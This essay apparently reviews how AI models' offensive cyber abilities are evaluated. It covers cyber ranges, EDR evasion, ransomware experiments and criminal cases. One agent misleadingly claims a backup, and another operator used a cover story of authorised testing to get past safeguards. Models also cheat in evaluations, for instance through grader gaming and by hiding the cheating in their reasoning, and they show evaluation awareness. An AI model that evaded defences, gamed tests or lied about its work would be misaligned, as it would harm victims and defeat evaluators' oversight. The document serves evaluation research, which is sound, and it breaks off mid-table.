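In 2025, the benchmark PACEbench found that none of the models it tested could bypass defences. By June 2026, when Liu and colleagues published AgentCyberRange, models were getting past some defences, but without stealth.

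Four of AgentCyberRange's eight simulated company networks require evasion, among other skills. The obstacles include antivirus software and a monitor that quarantines suspicious files and terminates malicious activity. Some agents lost access when antivirus software removed their program, then altered the program and quickly regained access. The researchers concluded that simple blocking based on known signatures is often not enough to stop such agents.

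There is no separate score for evasion, so the success rates measure only how much of a network the models captured, whether or not it was defended. With the sparsest prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 31.7%, well ahead of the other five systems, which averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. When the researchers counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's score rose to 43.9%, and to 68.3% with the fullest hints. An attacker who can try several times is more likely to succeed, but each failed attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice.

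The agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs that might have exposed them in a real company. Liu and colleagues consider stealth and discipline an open challenge for models. But the test gave the agents little reason to be quiet. The prompt encouraged them to work aggressively, use as much of their 500-step budget as they could, and capture many machines rather than concentrate on one. A simulated defender punished conspicuous behaviour in some networks, but the scoring didn't reward leaving few traces. The results therefore show how noisy models are when they pursue a high score. A fairly small change to the benchmark, making stealth part of the score, could test how quiet they can be.

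The networks also consist of Linux containers and exclude attacks on Windows domains, where much commercial EDR operates. If a model gets past the antivirus software in AgentCyberRange, that therefore does not show that it could get past a product such as Defender.

### Why tests against commercial EDR are hard to repeat

The obvious remedy is to put a commercial product into the range, but when Prinos and Brush did so, they found that the product kept changing.

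In their study, AI models defended the network, so the study does not measure how well models evade detection. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing tool sold by Horizon3.ai, where both researchers work. It attacked an extended version of the GOAD practice network. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's smaller Foundation-Sec-8B, read the results of each attack and chose which of Defender's rules to switch on. NodeZero attacked again after each round of changes. The study recorded about 2,400 attack actions across 20 attacks.

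Defender also has an autonomous component that restricts accounts, by default without human approval. This component recorded 111 blocking events in a baseline attack on 18 May 2026 and 991 in another on 20 May. The network and configuration were the same both times, with none of the optional rules switched on. The second attack also produced kinds of blocking that were absent from the earlier records.

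Part of the increase may have come from the testing itself. Alerts left over from one attack raise a machine's risk rating, and a higher rating makes Defender respond more forcefully to the next attack. In some early trials, Defender shut down the attacker so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Halfway through the study, the researchers began clearing old alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting the risk ratings between runs. The next two baselines recorded only 2 and 71 events, which suggests that the leftovers had greatly affected the earlier counts. Defender remained unpredictable even after the clean-up. Following the baseline with 71 events, one model's run ended with 34 and the other's with 924.

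This is a serious problem for testing attackers. If an evaluator had tested one model on 18 May and another on 20 May, the second would have faced about nine times as much blocking, and its lower score would have looked like a lack of skill. Repeating the test a month later would not necessarily help, because the product might have changed again. Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft updates it independently and they could not control for that. This removed a source of variation but made the target less like a normal company's systems.

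The choice of stolen account also affected the result. The autonomous component restricted essentially only the user account that NodeZero started with, and not the many others NodeZero used later. A model that happened to start with a different account might have met much more or much less resistance.

It is also hard to tell which part of the product stopped an attacker. The rules chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 1.8% of the blocks in its runs, and those chosen by Foundation-Sec-8B for 0.7%. The autonomous component made the rest. In one run, 71.4% of blocks came from the rules, but only because the autonomous component acted just twice. An evaluator who reported a single total would credit the rules with blocks made by the autonomous component.

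Even the logs are an imperfect record. For some rules, Defender reports each process at most once an hour, with the time of the first occurrence, so one entry may represent many blocks. One rule, meant to catch password theft, produced 55 entries during 370 theft attempts. Most or all of those entries came from ordinary Windows activity, so counting them would wrongly suggest that the rule caught 15% of the attempts. Defender's logs also lacked a matching block for two of the 15 actions that NodeZero's own records showed had been stopped.

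The summary figures have a similar problem. They show Defender preventing nothing in the baseline that had 111 blocking events, apparently because none of those events matched a step the researchers had recorded for the attacker. Whether Defender prevented 0% of that attack or somewhat more depends on how one matches the two sets of logs.

Open-source EDR avoids much of this trouble because it follows rules that the operator sets, and evaluators can freeze the version and inspect the code. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments used such tools. But open-source tools lack the autonomous components of the leading commercial products, so a model that evades them may still fail in a company that uses Defender.

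Some precautions would make tests against commercial products more useful. Evaluators can alternate between models so that a change in the product affects them about equally. They can also repeat a fixed reference attack at intervals to see whether the defences have changed, and publish the dates, settings and clean-up procedure. Prinos and Brush recommend checking the EDR's logs against the attacker's own records, and reporting side by side what the rules and the autonomous component each did. Their results come from one network, one attacking tool and one product, so other products may behave more consistently.

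These precautions make testing slower, since each attack took one to two hours and a full experiment up to four. A test that used them would also measure only how a model does on its first encounters with a product. Attackers can rehearse for as long as they like before approaching a victim, and the security company Sophos has found a criminal group that ran its own AI-assisted evasion laboratory.

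## Do the tests cover ransomware-like behaviour?

Most tests end before ransomware-like behaviour begins. The Zero Energy range ends when the model recovers an administrator's password hash, and other ranges typically end when the model captures a flag or gains control of some machines. At that point, a ransomware gang would have the access it needs but wouldn't yet have made any money.

A gang trying to profit from the four-machine company would look for data whose loss or publication would seriously harm the company. It would also look for backups, because a company that can restore its files has little reason to pay for a decryption key. It would then copy the data out, make the machines unusable and demand payment.

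Not every gang does all of this. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the crime back to the AIDS Trojan of 1989, which only encrypted files. Gangs such as Maze and LockBit later added data theft, a combination known as "double extortion". Some criminals now skip the encryption and only threaten to publish what they stole, which backups can't prevent.

A range can imitate much of this without harming anyone.

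| What a gang does | Harmless stand-in | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finds valuable data and backups | Invented files and a simulated backup server | Whether the owner would really miss them |
| Copies data out | A transfer to another machine inside the range | The volume of a real company's data |
| Makes systems unusable | Virtual machines that evaluators can restore | Cancelled operations, lost sales and weeks of repairs |
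| Demands money | A ransom note that only the evaluators read | The victim's fear, and the advice of lawyers, insurers and police |
| Negotiates and collects | A second model playing the victim | A real decision about whether to pay |

The volume of stolen data matters because a larger transfer gives defenders more time to notice. A flag leaves the network almost instantly, while a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Negotiation is the hardest part to imitate because a model playing a worried manager has nothing at stake, so its willingness to pay would depend mainly on its instructions.

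### The Ransomware 3.0 experiment

Raz and colleagues at New York University ran the fullest published test of the damaging stages. They built a prototype to find out whether a language model could carry out these stages without human direction, and what traces it would leave for defenders. The targets were a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each held 200 to 500 files, including 10 made-up sensitive documents. The model had to identify the sensitive files, decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, carry out that decision, and write a ransom note.

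The researchers used two sizes of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and prepared ten sets of files for each victim.

| Average across the three victims | Larger model (120B) | Smaller model (20B) |
|---|---|---|
| Files found | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files recognised | 69% | 63% |
| Targeted files successfully stolen, encrypted or destroyed | 96% | 90% |

Both models wrote a usable ransom note every time. They were worst at recognising sensitive files on the controller, where the larger model found 48% and the smaller one 38%. Raz and colleagues suggest that private documents are easy to recognise, whereas a configuration file may look unimportant until someone opens it. Their other measure of this skill is hard to trust. It shows the larger model succeeding in every controller run, although success supposedly requires finding all ten files and the model found fewer than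 half.

The larger model often refused to read out the contents of sensitive files, and completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the victim. The smaller model completed it in 90% to 100%. In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model refused this step but still encrypted nine files, and the only effect of the refusal was a less personal ransom note.

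The smaller model also made mistakes in encrypting files. It followed the specified method correctly in one of the eight runs where its encryption worked at all. An attacker could usually have adjusted the decryption program to fit the mistakes, but in rare cases the files might have been lost for good. That risk matters to a gang too, since victims have less reason to pay if they doubt they will get their files back.

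The experiment covered only part of a ransomware attack. It started with a foothold on the victim's machine and ended with the ransom note, so it left out negotiation and payment. The prototype did not try to spread, gain higher privileges or evade EDR. Each victim was a single machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could shut down a whole company. The researchers fixed the order of the stages in advance, so the models filled in a plan that people had written.

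Raz and colleagues report that the prototype showed none of the usual signs of ransomware, such as heavy disk activity. A program that encrypts nine files should show fewer of these signs than one that encrypts thousands, so this result is not very surprising. They also estimate that a run costs about $0.70 and argue that such low costs could make small victims worth attacking. Their estimate leaves out breaking in and collecting the ransom, which probably cost more.

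According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the security company ESET announced the prototype as the first AI-powered ransomware, under the name PromptLock, and learned two days later that it was a university project.

### A thin public record

Other published tests cover only fragments of a ransomware attack. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 models in an environment "designed to simulate the critical phases of a ransomware attack". The phases were scouting the network, finding weaknesses, exploiting them and acting on the machine afterwards. None specifically involved encrypting files or demanding money. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) summarises the outcome as no risk of autonomous attacks, but adds that Meta gave the models only a minimal harness. Those models are long outdated, so the test is mainly of historical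 interest.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether models can install software on machines and keep it there, which a ransomware gang would need to do between gaining control and doing damage. In 65 tasks with more than one machine, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, each installed software on at least one target 67.7% of the time. They differed considerably in how well they coordinated across several machines, which a gang would usually need to do to stop a whole company from working.

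Researchers can safely test attacks that disrupt physical equipment by using a model of the equipment. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. They estimated that this cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. The project was meant to help defenders rehearse, and the published result covers speed but not how much damage the attacks would have done. The Cooling Tower range also has an industrial target, but AISI reports only how often models completed the range.

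Ransomware appears more explicitly in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for testing defenders. A defender agent has to justify its response with evidence from the logs, such as signs of encryption, and predict what would happen if it did nothing, such as ransomware spreading to neighbouring machines. It must also weigh data safety against keeping the business running, a trade-off the MHBench defenders could ignore when they made every server unreachable.

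Some private tests may go further. Irregular builds its CyScenarioBench scenarios from real incidents, which could well include ransomware attacks, but it doesn't mention ransomware or extortion in its description of the method. There seems to be no published test in which a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company's network, steals the company's data, disables its systems and negotiates a ransom.

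### What criminals have done with AI

Criminals have already used AI in the stages that most ranges leave out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one person who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data but did not encrypt any.

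Claude helped break into the networks and move through them. It also chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000. The person gave Claude written instructions about methods and priorities, and a cover story that this was authorised security testing. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, so the case is much better evidence that AI can prepare extortion than that the extortion works.

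The same report describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not have programmed the encryption alone. Claude worked as a programmer, and the buyers would have carried out any attacks. Anthropic reports no victims of this software.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger thefts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A separate Russian-speaking actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data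 from one victim and sought $1.5 to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling it.

Anthropic says people still set the targets in these cyber operations and reviewed what the AI had stolen. It calls the cases notable rather than typical, and it can see only what happens on its own service. The cases therefore show what criminals can do with AI, but not how often they do it.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 that the security company Sysdig believes is the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a real victim's server and deleted entire databases. It did not save the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

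The rest of the extortion was just as careless. The agent wrote in its code that it had backed up the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming manuals. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to an active wallet, so the criminals may have supplied it themselves.

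"From start to finish" also needs qualifying. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports that Clark later clarified that a person had set up the operation and directed it at its target. Silicon Canals adds that people chose the victim and supplied the database password, which came from an earlier break-in. Sysdig could not identify the model, so nobody can compare the attack with that model's test scores.

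Four months later, *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, described a ransomware attack that the company had investigated. A person did some of the work at the keyboard, and an AI agent running in a loop did the rest. Evaluators usually test a model working alone, but all of these criminals worked with the model in some way.

### Is control of the network enough of a warning?

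Evaluators arguably don't need to watch a model do damage. Someone with administrator rights over a company's systems can delete or encrypt most of what is on them, and the remaining technical steps look easier than the break-in. In 2025, a small, freely available model could already do those steps on single machines. A criminal whose model could not write ransomware could buy some for a few hundred dollars. Extortion based on stolen data requires even fewer steps beyond those tested, because The Last Ones already ends with the model copying protected data. If a developer only wants to know whether a model needs strong safeguards, success on such a range is reason enough to add them.

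The argument is weaker for estimating how much harm to expect. After a model takes over its network, a company with backups that the model cannot reach might be working again within days, while a company with no backups might never recover. A range that checks only for administrator control would score the two attacks the same. Stealing or encrypting a whole company's data also takes time and attracts attention, and nobody was responding to alerts on Zero Energy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of attacking models should include active defenders, which seems especially important for these final stages.

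Failing on a range also doesn't show that a model is harmless. The JADEPUFFER agent already had the password to a database that its owner had left exposed to the internet, and it used no technique that Clark considered new or sophisticated. A model that could never finish Zero Energy might still be able to destroy a poorly protected company's data in this way.

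## How are results scored, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Suppose a model attacks the four-machine company ten times, with a fresh copy of the network each time. The evaluators divide the attack into four steps: get in through the web server, reach the file server, find the database password, and copy the customer record. The model completes all four steps in three runs, gets stuck after the second step in five runs, and never gets in during the other two. Each run takes an hour and costs $20.

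The evaluators could sum up these ten runs in several ways.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 3 of 10 runs (30%) | Whether the failed runs came close |
| Steps completed | 22 of 40 (55%) | Whether the model ever finished |
| Solved at least once | Yes | How often the model fails |
| Time per successful run | 1 hour | The seven hours spent on failures |
| Cost per success, with failures included | $67 | How much a single run costs |

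One headline could truthfully report that the model completed the attack, and another that it failed 70% of the time.

A "solved at least once" score depends heavily on the number of runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 28% chance of success per run has a 63% chance of at least one success in three runs and a 96% chance in ten.

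Some published results are hard to interpret because they don't include the number of runs per scenario. In Irregular's assessment, which omits this number, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and averaged 28% across all attempts. If the model had a 28% chance on every scenario and three runs at each, we would expect about four scenarios to go unsolved by chance alone, which matches the result. With ten runs each, we would expect fewer than one, so the four unsolved scenarios would have to be much harder for the model than the rest.

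*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a stricter rule, counting a task as within a model's "reach" only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. It defines "reliability" as the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. On AISI's 71 cyber puzzles, newer models scored higher on both measures and used fewer tokens per solution.

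A similar split, between how many scenarios a model can solve and how reliably it solves them, helps explain GPT-6 Astra's progress on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and averaged 59% over all ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six and averaged 27%. If each scenario had the same number of runs, Astra succeeded about 66% of the time on the scenarios it solved at least once, and Sol about 45%.

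MHBench uses a more lenient measure called "total acquisition", which Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* defines as the share of a network's valuable assets that an attacker captures across all its runs combined. If five runs each captured a different one of five databases, total acquisition would be 100%, even though no single run captured more than one database.

OpenAI reports an estimate by Irregular that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Some of that saving may come from Astra failing less often. On CyScenarioBench, Sol averages 3.7 runs per success and Astra averages 1.7, so Astra would cost less than half as much per success even if each run cost the same. Because the estimate assumes equal token prices, it measures how many tokens the models use, and an attacker's actual bill could be quite different.

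### Why long attacks are hard to predict

A model that is 98% reliable at every step has only a 52% chance of finishing a 32-step attack (0.98^32), if the steps are independent and one failure ends the run. It would complete about 23 steps on average, so it would score 73% for steps completed but 52% for finished attacks.

Allowing two independent tries at each step raises the chance of finishing to 99%. But some errors can make every later step harder, such as a failed login that gets an account locked or leads the security team to isolate a machine.

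In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. This shows that recovery matters, because if the first failure always ended the attack, a larger token budget would make no difference after that point.

Evaluators also cannot infer the reliability of each step from the completion rate. A model that always completes 31 steps and completes the other one 52% of the time finishes as often as a model that completes each of the 32 steps 98% of the time. The first would improve most from work on the one step it fails, while the second needs fewer errors across all the steps. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by recording where each run stopped.

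### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE+

A 50% success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the task was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for rating a scenario's difficulty before any model attempts it. The system extends SOLVE, which leading AI labs have used for 18 months to rate single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both systems rate difficulty for humans, because difficulty for models is less well established as a concept.

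SOLVE+, currently at version 0.5, covers six capabilities:

- vulnerability research;
- exploit development;
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance;
- operational security;
- social engineering;
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which means holding a long operation together and using a range of tools.

The scenario's writers divide it into steps and, for each step, score each of the first five capabilities from 0 to 10. Each capability score is a fixed weighted average of scores in finer categories, of which there are 21 in all. The writers use tables that describe what each number means. For example, the breadth of the search for information scores 0 if the challenge provides the exact target, and 8 if the attacker must explore many environments and some of the leads are misleading.

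The five capability scores, c₁ to c₅, then produce one score for the step:

step score = ln(Σ e^cᵢ − (n − 1)), with n = 5.

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security, and 0 for the other three capabilities. The exponentials are 20.1, 6.7, and three 1s, which add up to 29.8. Subtracting 4 gives 25.8, and the logarithm of that is 3.2. Subtracting 4 ensures that capabilities with a score of 0 add nothing.

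Irregular intends each extra point of difficulty to represent a roughly exponential increase, so the hardest capability a step requires mostly determines its score. Two capabilities at 3.0 would give 3.7 rather than 6.0. In one step, needing to stay hidden raised the difficulty by only about 0.2.

The same formula combines the step scores into a total, with n now the number of steps. The authors then divide the planning and orchestration score by 5 and add it to the total. That score normally goes no higher than 10, so it normally adds at most two points.

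Irregular demonstrates the system on a ten-step exercise that MITRE based on the methods of APT29, the Russian espionage group. The hardest step, lateral movement to a second machine, scores 3.4, and the next hardest scores 3.0. Orchestration scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the total of 5.4, so the ten steps together contribute about 4.6.

Irregular divides the scale into four bands:

| Score | Band | Who could solve it |
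|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4 to 6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7 to 8.9 | Hard | An expert |
| 9 to 10 | Expert | Someone with top skills |

In the APT29 exercise, every step is rated easy but the whole scenario is rated medium. This fits the idea that an operation is harder than its parts, but the formula always produces some increase when more than one step scores above zero.

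The arithmetic is exact, but people choose the input scores by judgement, and Irregular itself calls the scale subjective. It tries to limit disagreement between scorers by using the reference tables and an internal peer review of each scenario, but its introduction to SOLVE+ does not report how closely independent scorers agree. The divisor of 5 for orchestration is Irregular's "current best estimate", based on data that the introduction does not present.

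Evaluators must also judge how to divide an attack into steps, and their choice can change the total considerably. If one evaluator treats part of an attack as a single step at 3.0 and another treats it as two steps at 3.0 each, the second gets 3.7 for the same work. Ten steps at 3.0 come to 5.3 before orchestration. Irregular recommends that each step centre on one main capability, which helps, but two careful people could still divide an attack differently.

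A rating of how difficult a step is for humans can also be a poor guide to where models fail. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at Irregular's exploitation tasks but only about half the time at evasion. In SOLVE+, stealth adds little to the rating of a step that already requires difficult exploitation, even though stealth might be what stops the model. Irregular publishes the score for each step alongside the total, so readers can at least compare a model's failures with the ratings.

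Human ratings do have the advantage of letting evaluators estimate how much a model could help its user. If a model completes a step that normally needs an expert, a newcomer with access to the model may be able to complete that step too.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

A perfect record over a few runs is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but a model that succeeds only 73.5% of the time would do the same in 2.5% of 12-attempt tests (0.735^12).

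That calculation gives the lower end of an "exact" 95% confidence interval. The interval contains every success rate reasonably compatible with the result. It excludes rates so low that a result at least this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a result at least this bad would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
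| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

Ten runs per model are too few to distinguish Claude Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones from GPT-5.5's 2 of 10. Evaluators would need about 290 runs of each model to tell a true rate of 20% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 290 runs would cost almost $50,000 per model.

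The improvement from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the versions were equally good, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never completed it, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Large differences are clear after a few runs. For example, the confidence intervals for results of 12 of 12 and 0 of 10 don't overlap, and the interval for 0 of 10 is 0 to 31%.

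These intervals account only for random variation between runs. A model that succeeds twelve times on one network might still fail consistently on another with the same number of machines. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but those in AISI's July test were not, because some agents found what earlier ones had left on GitHub.

### Budgets, harnesses and safeguards

The same model can score substantially higher when it is allowed to use more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models that attempted AISI's cyber puzzles were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, meaning that their performance was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On the range called The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.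 More tokens would probably have changed those two scores little, but the other three models' scores on that range are better read as minimums.

A longer limit can also change how models compare. Yan describes ExploitGym, in which models have to build working exploits for 898 real software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos succeeded on 157 with two hours per task and on 204 with six. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, so the extra time widened the gap. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that in another test, doubling the limit from 300 to 600 turns narrowed the gap between two models. An evaluator who publishes results at only one limit may therefore exaggerate a model's lead or hide it.

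Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. In these cyber tests, AISI told models whether they had completed the task, so they could keep working after a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, repeated answers raised scores by about 9 percentage points without such feedback and 25 with it. The effect is probably smaller in a cyber range, where an attacking model can often check whether it has reached the database.

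The harness can make a bigger difference than any of this. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 MHBench networks instead of 3. Yan reports that when researchers removed Incalmo's broad steps for the model to choose from, it succeeded on none of the ten networks tested. Without Incalmo's programs for tracking machines and routes, it succeeded on between one and five. A harness that works well for one model may not suit another. On Cybench, a better terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly but made GPT-4o worse.

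Irregular tries several harnesses on FrontierCyber and reports the best result. This makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker would also pick the best harness. But it slightly inflates the score, because the best result is partly luck. If five equally good harnesses each had a true 50% success rate on 20 unrelated tasks, the best of them would score about 63% on average. The bias is much smaller with FrontierCyber's 197 challenges, and evaluators could remove it by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

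Safeguards, by contrast, can lower a score, even in tests run with safeguards off. AISI switches off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block suspicious requests, but a model may still refuse some requests because training can also teach it to decline them. The ExploitGym researchers used special access programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic and still met some refusals. Refusals lower a model's score unless evaluators exclude the refused tasks, as Liu and colleagues did.

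Protections on the target have a similar effect. ExploitGym reports that Claude Mythos's successes fell from 157 to 45 with standard system defences turned on. Giving only one of these numbers would be accurate but would tell readers little about systems in the other condition.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The effect of the harness undermined the main ranking in one prominent comparison, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, tested 18 American and Chinese models. The paper introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which scores models on finding vulnerabilities and on breaking into a live company network.

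The index is the average of two scores out of 100. The first measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The targets were a small program with a planted flaw and a large production program with a real, previously unreported flaw. The second measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to administrator control of the network, both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen verified the results using network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model could not earn points by claiming success.

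Each model controlled one attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or other supporting software. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Network control | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Network control | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
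| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Network control | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Network control | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |

Booz Allen's main finding was that only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, could carry out the whole attack. Yet four models took control of the network at least once. This seems to be because only Mythos did so in the harder condition, starting outside the network without a login. Mythos also succeeded in every attempt that began with a login. Booz Allen repeated each test but does not say how many times. If Mythos made three attempts with a login, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would start at 29%.

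The table shows another gap between best and average performance. Opus 4.8 never got beyond stealing credentials, but it has a higher intrusion score than GLM-5.2, which took over the network at least once. Presumably Opus 4.8 reached the middle stages more consistently.

The ranking also depends on giving the two scores equal weight. Kimi K3 ranks fifth on the index but eighth on intrusion alone. Eight models score exactly zero for finding flaws, even though Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted one. Perhaps some models never took that test, or the planted flaw didn't count toward the score. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out a similar problem with the real flaw. Booz Allen reports that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on it, but also that Anthropic's best models found it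 and Mythos could exploit it.

Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, and it "rivaled" Mythos. Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model in the ranking, had come 15th. The Next Web says this closed a 67-point gap, but Booz Allen published no index score for Sonnet with the harness, so the evidence doesn't support a claim that precise. The comparison may also apply only to the intrusion half. The experiment shows that Sonnet's low score greatly understated what it could do, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, because Booz Allen doesn't report how Mythos would perform with the same harness.

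Some of Sonnet's improvement may also have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model declined a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. The company adds that a model may refuse in one setting and comply when given specialised tools or a different framing. Without a count of refusals, readers cannot tell how much of a model's score reflects skill.

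Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the findings. The Next Web reports that it published the index alongside a product called Vellox Labs Guile, which is meant to disrupt autonomous attacks. The same release says that coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in the firm's own tests, but nobody outside the firm has checked that figure. The harness result deserves more confidence because it fits other evidence, such as Incalmo's. The precise ranking is less reliable, since it comes from an unknown number of runs and the firm admits that it did not test open-weight or Chinese models with optimised harnesses.

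### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A model can also score well because it already knows the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, because it was concerned about contamination, meaning that solutions might have been in the training data. Astra scored 39% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

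Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But an evaluator with only the first result would have concluded that Astra could exploit almost any flaw of this kind. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, so memory doesn't fully explain its lead over the older model.

Fresh tasks don't help if the model can find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file its staff had left accessible. It calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", in which a model passes the automatic check without solving the task as intended. In some cyber tasks, for example, models crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

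AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, by breaking an explicit rule or going outside the task's scope. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often. AISI reviewed the records with a language model, which misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher than measured.

An attempt to cheat inflates the score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published scores. It found no easy replacement for manual review. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

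How evaluators treat cheating can affect a result more than anything else. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
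| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which made the interval so wide. The tasks were not cyberattacks, but the same problem would arise in a cyber range where models often take forbidden shortcuts on the hardest steps.

### Do models recognise the test, or hold back?

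A model may behave differently if it believes that its target is fake or that its conduct is being assessed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of this "evaluation awareness". The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions, while working, that it is in a test, and the prompted measure is whether it can tell a test from ordinary use when asked.

The best recent evidence in cyber tests comes from Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They gave eight models cybersecurity challenges based on 100 scenarios, to see whether the models would attack people and systems outside the permitted scope. The results were as follows for the belief that the responses to the model's commands were fabricated:

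| Model | Runs in which it stated that the responses were fabricated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% |
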